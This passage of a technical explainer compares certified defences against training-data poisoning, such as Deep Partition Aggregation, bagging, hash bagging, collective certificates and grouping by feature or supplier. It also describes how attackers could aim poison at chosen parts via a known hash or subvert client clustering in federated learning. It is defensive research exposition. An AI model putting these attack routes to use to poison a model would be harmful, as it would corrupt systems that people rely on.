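| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 25 | 25 | 89.00% | 89.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 124 | 124 | 86.34% | 86.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 387 | 392 | 75.35% | 75.83% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 25 | 25 | 96.33% | 96.35% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 50 | 50 | 94.86% | 94.96% |
| GTSRB | 200 | 196 | 99 | 99 | 91.39% | 91.54% |
| GTSRB | 400 | 98 | 174 | 176 | 83.07% | 83.60% |

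Sorting never reduced the median certificate, and it raised base model accuracy in eight of the nine experiments. The median rose most on MNIST with 3,000 parts, from 606 to 645 label flips, or about 6%. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, it rose by only five flips.

The identical medians at small k are weak evidence that the two rules perform equally, because sorting had almost no room to improve them. They are at or near the maximum of k/2: 25 out of 25, 50 out of 50, 99 out of 100 and 124 out of 125. The base model accuracies have no such limit, but they also differ by no more than 0.15 percentage points in those rows, so the two rules seem nearly equivalent when parts are large.

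Uneven part sizes probably explain only some of the gain on MNIST. With sorted parts, the average error is 42.35% at 20 labels per part and 19.23% at 50. If error falls as a power of the number of labels, the curve through these two results can be averaged over the part sizes that a uniform hash would produce. This gives an expected loss from unevenness of a little under 2 percentage points with 3,000 parts and about 0.3 with 1,200, compared with measured losses of 2.61 and 2.13 points. The estimate is rough because it uses only two results, but with 1,200 parts it is well below the measured loss.

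Levine and Feizi noticed a related discrepancy. MNIST with 1,200 parts and CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts both average 50 labels per part, but hashing lowered accuracy by 2.13 points on MNIST and by only 0.48 on CIFAR-10.

Sorting may also help because it gives the parts similar contents. Neighbouring images in the sorted list begin with the same pixels, and dealing them out sends them to different parts. This could make each model more accurate but also make the models' errors more alike. The MNIST results fit that explanation. With 1,200 parts, the sorted models were individually more accurate than the hashed ones, but their vote was slightly less accurate, at 95.62% compared with 95.74%. With 3,000 parts, the votes were almost equally accurate. Levine and Feizi also suspected that the sorted models' outputs were more correlated. Shuffling the trusted images before dealing them out would test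 this explanation, since it would equalise the sizes without matching the contents.

Training all the models with the same random seed, instead of different ones, makes a difference of similar size. With 3,000 sorted parts on MNIST, it raised the median certificate from 645 to 663 but, unlike sorting, also reduced the accuracy of the vote from 93.90% to 91.60%.

Equal sizes matter much more when the parts are tiny. In an experiment on telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, Levine and Feizi split 13,007 training images into 13,007 parts, so each model had exactly one label. They first grouped the unlabelled images into two clusters. Each model predicts the label of its one labelled image if the test image is in the same cluster, and the other digit if it isn't.

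The vote classified 95.5% of test images correctly, and every correct prediction had a certificate of 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the training labels. A uniform hash would have left about 37% of the parts empty, and the models for those parts would have been without any labels.

### What the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox does

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library of attacks and defences, implements DPA with hashing, not sorting. By default, it creates 50 models and assigns each input to a part using the sum of its values modulo the number of models, which is Levine and Feizi's rule. The sum depends only on the input's own values, not its label, so the default rule meets the independence condition and flipping a label affects only one part.

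Data preparation can still cause problems. Programmers often rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 before training. The sum for an MNIST digit is then at most 784, and it must be rounded to a whole number to identify a part. This matters little with 50 parts, but with 1,000 at least 215 would be empty. Far more would be empty in practice, because the digits are mostly black background, and each remaining part would contain digits with similar amounts of ink. Normalising with the average of the whole data set is worse because it invalidates the certificate. Users can avoid both problems by supplying their own hash function, such as MD5 applied to the original pixels, though the library also accepts functions that violate the condition.

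A certifiable ensemble needs more than a valid assignment rule. The documentation for this class describes no option to sort the points within each part or fix the random seeds, and no function that calculates a certificate, so users have to do these steps themselves. They also have to set the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox to count the models' predicted classes as votes rather than add up their probabilities, because DPA's formula applies only to votes.

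## Random samples compared with hashed parts

Hashing puts every training point in exactly one part. Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, gives each base model an independent random sample of the training set, so a point may appear in several samples or in none. Breiman introduced bagging in 1996 to make predictions more accurate, and Biggio and colleagues suggested it as a defence against poisoning in 2011, though without a proof. Jia, Cao and Gong provided a certificate for it at about the same time as DPA appeared.

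Sample sizes that are good for accuracy are too large for certification. Levine and Feizi cite a recommendation to give each model half of the training set, but a single poisoned point would then reach about half of the models. A certified defence needs small samples, such as 50 points out of 60,000.

### A certificate with a small chance of being wrong

*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains that Jia, Cao and Gong define the prediction as the majority vote of models trained on every possible sample. With 60,000 points and samples of 50, there are about 10²³⁹ possible samples, so nobody can count the full vote. Instead, the defender trains hundreds or thousands of models on random samples and uses their votes to estimate each class's share of the full vote. Because this estimate can be off, the certificate holds only with high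 probability, typically 99.9%.

This uncertainty greatly weakens the guarantee when there are few models. If 20 models all agree, the defender can be 99.9% sure only that their class has at least 71% of the full vote. With 1,000 unanimous models, the figure is 99.3%. If the 0.1% chance of error has to cover 10,000 test inputs at once, 20 unanimous models guarantee only a 45% share, which is not a majority. That may be why Chen and colleagues obtained no probabilistic certificates from 20 models on two data sets.

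### 200 flipped labels under each rule

Levine and Feizi worked out how random samples would compare with disjoint parts if the defender could train infinitely many models and so had no estimation error. They considered label flips, which leave the number of training points m fixed. Each model sees the labels of s points chosen at random, and the attacker flips r labels. The probability that a model sees at least one flipped label is

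p = 1 − C(m − r, s) / C(m, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the worst case, all these models switch from the winner to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if the winner leads by more than 2p of the vote.

If m labels are split into k disjoint parts of s = m/k labels each, r label flips can change at most r parts, and so affect at most a fraction r/k = rs/m of the models.

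With 60,000 training points, 50 labels per model and 200 flipped labels, the probability p that a random sample contains a flipped label is 0.154. With disjoint parts, the flips can affect at most 200 of the 1,200 parts, a share of 0.167. The winning label therefore needs a lead of about 31 percentage points with random samples and 33 with disjoint parts.

The two figures are close because each model's training data contains 0.167 flipped labels on average under either rule. With random sampling, about 1.2% of the samples contain two or more flipped labels, and the extra ones do no further damage because the proof already treats a model as lost after one. With disjoint parts, the attacker can pick 200 points from 200 different parts, so that each flipped label affects a different model. An attacker who picked points at random would hit about 184 of the 1,200 parts, a share of 0.154, the same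 as with random sampling.

As the attack grows, more flips fall in the same random sample, so the gap widens. At 485 flips, the median certificate of the sorted ensemble with 1,200 parts, the shares are 0.334 for random samples and 0.404 for disjoint parts. An infinite random ensemble would need a lead of 67 percentage points, compared with 81 for disjoint parts. Levine and Feizi's argument that using disjoint parts makes little difference is convincing at 200 flips but weaker at the attack sizes their own ensembles can withstand.

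In return, the defender gets an exact certificate from a finite number of models. The 1,200 models trained on disjoint parts cast all the votes, so there is nothing to estimate and no chance of failure. With random samples, the defender must require a larger lead to allow for estimation error, and can reduce this allowance only by training more models. In practice, this seems to matter more than the theoretical advantage of random samples. Levine and Feizi report that Jia, Cao and Gong's median certificates were smaller than their own on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

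### Random samples that stay fixed

A defender could avoid the estimate by drawing the samples once, recording which points are in each, and certifying the vote of the models trained on them. But an exact certificate must hold against an attacker who knows the samples, and by chance some points end up in far more samples than others. If 50 models each get 1,200 of 60,000 images, an image is in one sample on average, but around 30 images will be in six or more. An attacker who alters five of these images, chosen so that their samples overlap little, can affect more than half of the models and overturn every prediction.

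Chen and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training pictures of clothing in ten classes. With 50 fixed random samples, their exact method certified no predictions against an attack budget of five. The probabilistic method still certified 66.33%, because its guarantee applies to the average over all possible samples, in which every point has equal influence. Chen and colleagues rank the probabilistic method last for random samples, but in their tables this ranking holds at the smallest budget tested and not at larger ones. At the smallest budget, the probabilistic method certified 68.97% of predictions and the exact pointwise method 74.32%.

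### Hash bagging

Chen and colleagues' solution, hash bagging, replaces the random draw with hash functions. Suppose the defender has N training points and wants G models with about K points each. If G × K = N, one hash function is enough, and the result is DPA's split.

For other combinations, the defender divides N by K and rounds down to get Ĝ, the number of parts each hash function produces. The first Ĝ models train on the parts from one hash function, the next Ĝ on those from another, and so on until every model has data. To train 100 models on 1,200 points each from a set of 60,000, the defender needs two hash functions that produce 50 parts each. If G × K is smaller than N, some parts go unused and the points in them have no effect.

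Each hash function puts a point in only one of its parts, so with two functions, inserting or deleting a point changes at most two models. In general the limit is G/Ĝ, rounded up, which is the d_h of the generalised theorem. An attacker who knows both functions can choose which two models to change, because about one in 2,500 variants of an image falls in any given pair of parts.

Hash bagging was about as accurate as ordinary bagging, and its accuracy varied less between hash functions than ordinary bagging's did between random draws. The extra models added little robustness, however. On two data sets, Chen and colleagues found that certified accuracy was roughly equal with 20 and 40 models, each trained on 5% of the data, because one insertion affects the same share of votes in both cases (one in 20 or two in 40). When they varied the number of models on Fashion-MNIST and the sample size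 on CIFAR-10, certified robustness was highest when the samples together contained each training example exactly once, as in DPA's disjoint split.

Hash bagging is therefore mainly useful when the base models need more data than disjoint parts provide. Overlapping parts can tighten certificates only if the defender accounts in more detail for which models share a point, as in Wang and colleagues' method.

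### Certifying many predictions at once

DPA's certificates are pointwise, so they allow the attacker a different attack for each test input. In reality, the attacker has to use the same poisoned points against every input. A collective certificate accounts for this by giving a proved lower bound on how many predictions in a given batch stay the same under any single attack within the budget.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with three models, three images and an attacker who can control one model. The votes could be as follows:

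| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | dog | cat | cat | cat |
| Image B | cat | dog | cat | cat |
| Image C | cat | cat | dog | cat |

The attacker can change any one of these predictions, so none has a pointwise certificate. But controlling model 1 can change only the predictions for images B and C, because model 1 already votes "dog" on image A. Controlling either of the other two models also leaves one prediction unchanged, so the collective certificate is 1.

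Chen and colleagues calculate the certificate for hash bagging with an integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables. Each model has a variable that is 1 if the attacker changes the model and 0 otherwise. For each hash function, the number of changed models cannot exceed the attack budget, in which an altered point again counts twice.

For every test input, the program removes the changed models' votes for the winning class and adds a vote for a rival class from each changed model that did not already vote for it. The solver searches for the set of models that, if changed, would overturn the most predictions. The certificate is the batch size minus the number of overturned predictions.

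With 20 models and a budget of five, there are 15,504 sets of models to check, but with 50 models and a budget of ten, there are about 10 billion. The problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for solving every large case. Chen and colleagues save time by leaving out predictions that no attack within the budget could change. They can also split the remaining test inputs into smaller batches and add up the worst cases. This is safe but pessimistic, because it lets the attacker choose a new attack for each batch. With one input per batch, the result is the pointwise certificate.

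The table gives their certified accuracy on four test sets of 10,000 inputs. Bank is about whether a bank's telephone marketing succeeds, and Electricity is about whether prices go up or down. Both have about 35,000 training points and two classes. The hashed samples in these rows are ordinary DPA parts. The collective figures for hashed parts on the two image sets use smaller batches.

| Data set | Models | Attack budget | Fixed random samples, collective | Hashed parts, pointwise | Hashed parts, collective |
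|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 20 | 1 | 35.88% | 77.88% | 78.31% |
| Bank | 20 | 5 | 0% | 38.17% | 38.81% |
| Electricity | 20 | 1 | 73.94% | 76.81% | 77.01% |
| Electricity | 20 | 5 | 0% | 73.62% | 74.58% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 5 | 0% | 86.35% | 87.16% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 10 | 0% | 82.46% | 83.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 5 | 0% | 58.64% | 61.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 0% | 47.05% | 51.13% |

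Replacing fixed random samples with hashed parts makes a much bigger difference than replacing pointwise certificates with collective ones. The collective certificate still adds 4.08 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at a budget of ten, without retraining any model. On Electricity at a budget of one, the pointwise method allows that 142 predictions could change, counting both correct and incorrect ones, compared with 85 for the collective method.

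Chen and colleagues consider the collective certificate more practical because a poisoned training set affects all predictions at once. That is reasonable if the attacker wants to make a spam filter worse for everybody. But someone who wants to get one particular scam email through can devote the whole attack to it, and a collective certificate does not identify which predictions are safe.

### Randomised training in 2026

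Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) makes training itself random. At each step it draws a random batch of training points, limits how much any one of them can change the model, and adds noise. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives poisoning certificates for this method and compares them with DPA's.

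To analyse both defences in the same way, it treats DPA as choosing one of N parts at random and using that part's model. If R points change, the chosen part is affected with probability at most R/N, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 2R/N, much as in DPA's theorem. The analysis counts an altered point as one change, although it should count as two with a content hash.

Under the shared framework, a defender can also combine DPA with noise on the test input to certify against backdoors whose trigger is a small change to the image. If the trigger alone can shift the noisy prediction's probabilities by at most δ, the trigger and R insertions together can shift them by at most R/N + (1 − R/N)δ, where N is the number of parts. With 100 parts, ten insertions and a δ of 0.2, this bound is 0.28.

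The experiments compare DP-SGD with DPA using 100 parts on CIFAR-10 and 100 to 200 on MNIST. The paper plots the results but does not say which method is better, and the improvement it reports is over earlier certificates for DP-SGD. It also corrects one of these, by Liu and colleagues (2023), which had underestimated how far several poisoned points together can move the model. Such mistakes are less likely with DPA because its proof only involves counting changed parts. DP-SGD also requires training many models to estimate the vote, and its certificates are probabilistic.

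*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines bagging with noise on the training data. Rose and Oprea assume an attacker who can replace training points but not insert or delete them. They trained 10,000 models on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, and mainly compared their defence with other randomised ones.

The noise helps when the attacker can change each poisoned image only slightly. On MNIST, the certificates were much larger than those of plain bagging when the attacker could change each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1, but almost the same when the limit was 2. DPA with a content hash cannot benefit from such a limit, because any change to an image counts as a full alteration.

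## Assigning points by features or with a learned rule

Hashing and random sampling ignore how similar two training points are, so they scatter similar points over many parts. Other defences use the points' features, and researchers use the term "feature partitioning" for quite different designs. Suppose a spam filter's training data is a table with one row per email and columns for the sender's country, the length and the number of links. The defender could assign each email by a fixed rule about its features, such as sending every email with more than five links to part 1. An algorithm could also learn the rule, for example by clustering the emails and giving each cluster its own part. Or the defender could divide the columns instead of the rows, so that one model is trained only on the country of every email and another only on the length.

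Dividing the columns protects against an attacker who controls certain features, such as one sensor in a network, and can alter them in every training row and every test input. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2024), in *Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, give each base model all the rows but only its own columns, so each feature the attacker controls can change at most one vote. In the simplest version, feature partition aggregation, the certificate is again half the vote margin, but it counts features instead of training points. It assumes that the labels are clean, because every model trains on all of them. The median certificate is 11 of 1,024 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 9 of 784 on MNIST. Adding the second round of voting that Rezaei and colleagues designed for DPA raises these medians to 13 and 12. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Partitioning for Robust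 Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, had already divided columns among decision trees, but only to defend against changes to test inputs. They used 2b + 1 sets of columns, so that an attacker who alters b features reaches a minority of the trees. For images, Hammoudeh and Lowd found that assigning pixels at regular intervals gave higher certified accuracy than a random split, by up to 15.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on MNIST. On tables of unordered features, neither way was consistently better.

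### Clustering the training points

The best argument for putting similar rows in the same part is that it could limit the damage from bulk attacks. As explained earlier, a content hash scatters a thousand variants of one spam message over about 632 of 1,000 parts. A rule that sent similar messages to the same part would let them affect only one model, and so only one vote.

A common way to group similar points is k-means, an algorithm that chooses k centres to minimise the squared distances between points and their nearest centres. But the certificate is void if the defender runs k-means on data that an attacker can poison. Suppose the defender clusters six points with the values 1, 2, 5, 6, 9 and 10 into three parts, and the attacker inserts a point with the value 100.

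| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 9, 10 |
| After inserting 100 | 1, 2, 5 | 6, 9, 10 | 100 |

The new point is so far from the others that the best clustering gives it its own centre, leaving two centres for the original six points. One insertion changes all three parts, so the rule breaks the independence condition as badly as a seeded shuffle does.

The defender can solve this problem by fixing the rule before collecting the training data. For example, the defender can run k-means once on trusted data, such as a company's own photographs, store the centres, and assign each new training point to the part with the nearest stored centre. An inserted point can't move the centres, so it changes only one part and DPA's certificate applies. If a neural network extracts the features, the defender has to train it on trusted data too.

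Frozen clusters can have an advantage over a hash when the attacker can change each image only slightly. A slightly altered image usually stays in the same cluster, so it changes one part, whereas a content hash may send it to a different part and change two. Only images close to a boundary between clusters can switch clusters. If there are only three such images in the training set, r alterations can change at most r + 3 parts, compared with 2r under a hash.

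### When the clusters match the classes

Clustering images by their features can produce a certificate that is valid but useless. Similar images often have the same label, so ten clusters may match ten classes. Each of the ten models then trains on a single class and predicts that class for every input. Every class gets one vote, so the margin is 1 − 1 = 0 and the certificate is zero for every input. The tie-breaking rule always returns the class with the smallest index, so the ensemble is right only about images in that class. The result is the same with 50 clusters, five for each class, because every class gets five votes.

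Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *CARVY-FL*, measured a milder version of this effect in federated learning. In federated learning, devices or organisations called clients each train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting model changes to a server, which averages them. Nakada and colleagues simulated 100 clients with 50 MNIST images each. Twenty clients had only the digits 0 and 1, another twenty had only 2 and 3, and so on. They divided the clients into 20 groups, trained one model per group and took a vote over the models' predictions.

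When every group contained clients with the same two digits, the vote was right on 26.7% of test images. Assigning clients by a hash of their identity number gave 89.7%, and deliberately mixing different clients in each group gave 90.2%.

Similar groups do so badly because only four of the 20 models have seen any given digit, and the correct class therefore gets about four votes at most. Each of the other four pairs of digits has four models, which almost always vote for one of their own two digits, so at least one digit in each pair gets two or more votes. The margin is at most 4 − 2 = 2, so no certificate can cover more than one malicious client.

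Hashed and mixed groups had nearly the same clean accuracy, but mixed groups gave much stronger certificates. With hashed groups, certified accuracy stayed above 80% against up to two malicious clients, above 60% against three and above 20% against five. With mixed groups, it stayed above 80% against five and above 60% against nine. No ensemble of 20 models can withstand more than ten malicious clients.

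The difference probably arises because some hashed groups lack a digit, whereas every model trained on a mixed group has seen every digit. If each of the 20 clients with a given digit has a 1 in 20 chance of landing in a particular hashed group, the chance that none of them does is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so about 13 models have seen the digit and seven have not. Half the margin is then 3 if those seven all vote for the same wrong digit, and about 5 if they spread their votes.

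So the experiment supports making the parts as alike as possible, rather than clustering the data. Levine and Feizi did this to some extent by sorting the images and assigning them to the parts in turn.

However, the certificates for the mixed groups assume that the attack begins only after the groups are formed. To form them, the server asks all clients to train briefly, clusters the changes they send back to find clients with similar data, shuffles each cluster and builds groups by taking one client from each. A malicious client could imitate clients with other digits during this process. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that it could influence its own cluster this way, but it could also disturb the other clients. One cluster would have 21 members instead of 20 and another would have 19. The shuffles would then come out differently, most of the groups could change, and there would be a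 21st group.

Their certified accuracy is computed from honest clients and allows each malicious client to affect one group. It therefore covers clients that the attacker takes over after the server forms the groups, but not clients that are malicious from the start. Even without an attack, the clustering produced 25 groups instead of 20 in two of the 40 runs on Fashion-MNIST.

### Attackers who vary the poison

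A defender can remove the ties and still keep near-copies together by making the clusters much smaller than the parts. For example, they could freeze 10,000 centres and assign each point to one of 50 parts by hashing the number of its nearest centre. Each part would then receive about 200 small clusters from all over the data, and a thousand versions of the same message would mostly land in one part. Standardising messages before hashing them is a simple version of this idea.

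But assigning points by their features would not enlarge a certificate that counts poisoned points, because an attacker who is free to vary the poison can reach a different part with each point. A spammer can write one message about pills, one about loans and one about parcels, and someone planting a backdoor can put the same trigger on pictures of cats, ships and lorries. If the centres are public, the attacker can check in advance where each point will go, just as with a public hash. In a vote of 33 to 17, nine well-chosen points could still be enough to change the prediction, since half the margin is 8.

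The defender gains a guarantee measured in clusters rather than individual points. The same margin covers any number of poisoned points in up to eight clusters. This helps against a spammer who sends one message in bulk, but it adds almost nothing against a careful attacker who needs only a few points.

### Routing suspicious points to one model

If a defender could recognise poisoned points, it would make sense to put them all in one part and sacrifice that part's vote. Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, tried this approach, using three warning signs to estimate how risky each training point is:

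- **Boundary:** the point's distance from the line that a simple classifier draws between the two classes.
- **Neighbourhood:** its average distance from nearby points with the same label and from nearby points with the other label.
- **Position:** its distance from the centre of its own class and from the centre of the other class.

In the version that worked best, the defender counts how many signs flag each point, sends the points with the highest count to the first model and divides the rest evenly among the others.

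Bena and colleagues tested ensembles of 3 to 33 models on two data sets, one for detecting musk molecules (Musk2) and one for detecting spam (Spambase). The attacker flipped the labels of 2% to 11% of the training points from class 1 to class 0, to make the model miss more cases of class 1. They therefore measured recall, the share of class 1 test points that the model correctly classifies.

On Spambase, routing the riskiest points to one model raised recall by an average of 0.020 over a single undefended model, compared with 0.014 for an ordinary hash. The test set contains only about 450 emails in the attacked class, so the two defences differ by about three emails. Routing's advantage was larger when at least 6% of the points were poisoned, at 0.047 over the undefended model. A version that treated a point as risky after a single flag and sent all such points to one model lowered recall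 by 0.468, presumably because it took too many clean points away from the other models.

The results on Musk2 are stronger evidence against the idea. Bena and colleagues included a test in which the defender knows exactly which points are poisoned.

| Defence | Average recall on Spambase | Average recall on Musk2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, poisoned points removed | 0.874 | 0.841 |
| Ensemble, all poisoned points sent to one model | 0.845 | 0.722 |
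| Single undefended model | 0.804 | 0.793 |

On Musk2, even perfect routing was worse than no defence. Bena and colleagues attribute this to the small data set, which has 1,525 training points, and to the attacks concentrating on a few regions of the data. Moving every poisoned point to one model leaves the others with few examples from those regions.

The attacks were also unusually easy for the warning signs to detect. One attack flips the points closest to the boundary of a linear classifier, and the boundary sign measures that distance. The other flips the points closest to the centre of the opposite class, and the position sign measures that distance. The flagging thresholds differed between attacks, although a real defender would not know which attack to expect. The attacker also did not try to avoid being flagged.

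Bena and colleagues report measurements but prove no certificate. DPA's certificate would not apply to their rule, because the defender calculates the warning signs from the whole training set, including any poison. One flipped label can move the boundary and the class centres, which changes the flags on points the attacker never touched. Because the rule deals out the remaining points in turn, these changes then affect other parts too. To make the rule certifiable, the defender would have to calculate the warning signs from trusted data only and assign the remaining points by a hash instead of in turn.

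### Graphs with trusted features

In a graph, a rule based on features can be safe when the attacker can change other data but not the features. For the citation network Cora-ML (2,810 papers and 7,981 links), Gosch and colleagues trust the papers' features and hash them with MD5 to assign labels and links to parts. A false label or link therefore changes only one part.

MD5 scatters similar papers across the parts, so the parts do not end up with one class each. Clean accuracy drops because there are so few labels to divide. The training set has 843, so 80 parts get an average of between ten and eleven each, for seven classes. Clean accuracy is 78.77% without splitting, about 40% with 80 parts and just over 20% with 100.

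To generate extra labels, each model relies on similarity within its own part. Papers that cite one another usually belong to the same class, so a model can spread its few labels along the links. At each step, every paper gets a new score for each class:

new scores = 0.9 × (combined scores of the linked papers) + 0.1 × (the paper's own label, if it has one)

The combined scores are weighted by how many links the papers have. After the scores settle, the model takes the 50 highest-scoring papers in each class and uses their predicted classes as pseudo-labels. On Cora-ML, this adds at most 350 pseudo-labels to the about ten real labels. The model then trains on all of them, adds its own most confident predictions as further pseudo-labels, and trains again.

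One poisoned label may corrupt dozens of pseudo-labels, but only in its own part, so the certificate still holds. Clean accuracy recovers to 70–80% on most of the data sets.

Links are harder to divide than labels. If the 7,981 links in Cora-ML are split into 50 parts, each model gets about 160 of them, so at least 2,490 of the 2,810 papers have no link. A model that ignores the links and classifies each paper by its features alone can't be affected by false links, and it reaches 74.02% accuracy. A voting defence is worthwhile only if it does better than that. On its own, the ensemble falls below this baseline at about 30 parts. Gosch and colleagues show that an earlier partitioning defence for graphs was below the baseline on every data set they tried.

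Their own solution is to have each model predict the missing links. The model trains once, connects the pairs of papers it most confidently places in the same class, and trains again on the denser graph. In a comparison of three kinds of graph network, clean accuracy rose to around 80% when the defence covered false labels, 76% when it covered false links and 67% when it covered both. The 76% is not far above what a model without links achieves on Cora-ML or PubMed, a larger citation network. On CiteSeer, another citation network, a model that ignores the links reaches 70.35%. Even without an attack or any splitting, two of the three graph networks score lower (67.46% and 64.98%), and the third reaches only 72.30%.

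The method also depends on linked papers usually belonging to the same class. On synthetic graphs, it started to help when about 60% of links joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. In Cora, a data set closely related to Cora-ML, 81% of links join papers of the same class. On a network where links mostly join different classes, such as buyers and sellers, spreading labels along the links would mislead the models.

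### Grouping by supplier

Putting related points in the same part enlarges the guarantee if the parts match a real limit on the attacker. Often that limit is the number of suppliers the attacker controls, such as user accounts, hospitals or data-labelling companies. If all of a supplier's data goes to the same part, a malicious supplier can change only one vote, however much of its data it poisons.

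In *FLCert*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) apply this to federated learning by hashing each client's user ID. They point out that certificates which count poisoned examples are of little use in that setting, because a single client can poison as many of its own examples as it likes. Their certificate uses the same formula as DPA's but counts malicious clients. Unlike a content hash, the hash of a user ID stays the same when a client replaces all its data, so the client still affects one group and counts only once.

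One experiment divided MNIST evenly among 1,000 clients and the clients among 500 groups. Certified accuracy was 81% against 100 malicious clients. For each certified image, the correct digit therefore led by at least 200 of the 500 votes.

Those 100 clients hold about 6,000 of the 60,000 training images. If they altered all of them, this would count as 12,000 changes under a content hash, and DPA would need at least 24,000 parts, averaging 2.5 images each, to certify a single prediction. Grouping by client makes the guarantee possible without improving the models.

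*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) describes an earlier version that used random samples of clients instead of disjoint groups. It reported a certified accuracy of 88% against 20 malicious clients out of 1,000. The difference from the later result is mostly due to the smaller attack budget, so it is not evidence that random samples are better.

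The number of data suppliers limits the number of useful parts. One of the data sets in *FLCert* contains smartphone sensor readings from 30 people. At most 30 parts can contain any data, so the vote cannot withstand more than 15 malicious people, even if each person contributed thousands of readings.

Suppliers also tend to differ, so some models may again never see some of the classes. If the list of suppliers is fixed and the attacker can only take over existing ones, the defender can mix them deliberately, using trusted information such as each hospital's speciality. If new suppliers can join, the mixing must follow a rule that newcomers cannot disrupt, and hashing the supplier IDs is the safe choice.

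Grouping by supplier gives a useful guarantee only if suppliers are hard to create. Cao and colleagues assume that a client cannot change its user ID after registering, but note that an attacker can simulate many smartphones on one powerful computer. In the spam campaign described earlier, 50 accounts sent ten thousand false reports. With 500 groups, the filter could certify against those 50 accounts any prediction with a lead of 100 votes. If the spammers could buy 300 accounts, no prediction would be safe, because 500 models can withstand at most 250 malicious accounts. A defender should therefore group by whatever is hardest for an attacker to obtain. If accounts are cheap but each needs a payment card, hashing the card number limits the attacker to one vote per card.

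Other methods also treat the supplier as the unit of attack but don't train separate models to vote. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) describes "source-based learning", in which each source's data stays in its own sandbox and a robust rule combines the sources' influence on one model. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) weights each supplier by comparing its data with a small trusted data set. The comparison measures how much any candidate model's performance could differ between the two, and suppliers with a large difference get little weight.

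This method suits a crowdsourcing project in which some workers are careless, because it makes full use of the good data and needs only one final model. But Konstantinov and Lampert prove a bound on average error, not a certificate for each prediction. If five of a supplier's 1,000 examples are poisoned, they can shift its average loss by at most 0.5% of the maximum, so the supplier would probably keep most of its weight. A targeted attack may need only five examples. A vote over suppliers works the same way whether or not the poison is detectable.

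### Image regions and patch attacks

Defences against adversarial patches show how much a defence can gain by dividing its input to match the shape of the attack. In a patch attack, an attacker changes one connected area of a test image, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. The training data may be clean, but the counting argument is the same as for poisoning confined to one stretch of time. Levine and Feizi relate DPA to their earlier patch defence, (de)randomised smoothing, which classifies an image many times from small regions and takes a vote.

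If each of 32 models sees one column of a 32 × 32 pixel image, a patch of 5 × 5 pixels covers five columns and can change at most five votes, so a lead of ten votes is enough to withstand it. If the defender instead assigns the pixels at regular intervals to 180 models, the 25 pixels of the patch go to 25 different models, and the correct class needs a lead of 50. That is 28% of the votes, compared with 31% for the columns, so splitting by column has no advantage against a square patch of this size.

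The patch's shape matters much more. A patch that is 24 pixels tall and one pixel wide covers a single column and can change one vote out of 32. Turned on its side, the same patch covers 24 columns and can overturn any prediction. Scattering the pixels gives the same guarantee in both cases, because the patch's 24 pixels go to at most 24 models.

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared real defences on CIFAR-10 against rectangular patches of all eight shapes with an area of 24 pixels. The table also gives results for a 5 × 5 pixel patch. BagCert is another defence designed for patches.

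| Defence | 24 pixels, worst shape | 24 pixels, best shape | 5 × 5 square |
|---|---|---|---|
| (De)randomised smoothing | 0% | 72.68% | 57.69% |
| BagCert | 43.11% | 60.17% | 59.95% |
| Feature partition aggregation | 41.60% | 41.60% | 40.95% |

(De)randomised smoothing certifies 31 percentage points more of the test images than feature partition aggregation when the patch has a favourable shape, but it certifies no images when the shape is unfavourable. Feature partition aggregation makes no assumption about shape, and its figures also hold if the attacker changes the same pixels in every training image. The specialised defences assume a single patch, so a second sticker elsewhere on the sign would weaken their guarantees further.

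## When one poisoned point cannot change a model's vote

DPA's certificate treats every base model as if one poisoned point could switch its vote to any class. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, call this the unit-cost assumption. It is exactly true of Levine and Feizi's 13,007 models with one label each, but much less plausible for a model trained on 1,000 photographs, where one wrong label is 0.1% of the total.

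Suppose three models all vote "cat", and turning them to "dog" takes 40, 55 and 60 label flips. The attacker must turn two of the three, which takes at least 40 + 55 = 95 flips, so the certificate is 94. If we assumed instead that a single flip could turn any model, the certificate would be 1.

When it takes several poisoned points to change a model's vote, it matters how many fall in the same part. Suppose changing any model's vote takes 40 false reports, and a hash scatters the spam campaign's 10,000 over 1,000 parts. Each part gets about ten, so every model keeps its vote. Even if the spammers know the hash and aim 40 reports at each of 250 parts, they change only 250 votes, which cannot overturn a lead of more than 500. Splitting by week would lose one or two votes to the same campaign. But if the campaign were five times larger, the hash would put about 50 reports in each part and nearly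 every model's vote would change, while the weekly split would still lose only one or two.

The best number of parts also changes. If it doubles, the attacker has to change twice as many votes, but each model learns from half as much data, so its vote may take fewer poisoned points to change. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that if every vote takes two poisoned points to change, the ensemble can match the certificates of one whose votes each take one point to change and which has about twice as many models, each trained on half the data.

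### Finding out what a vote costs

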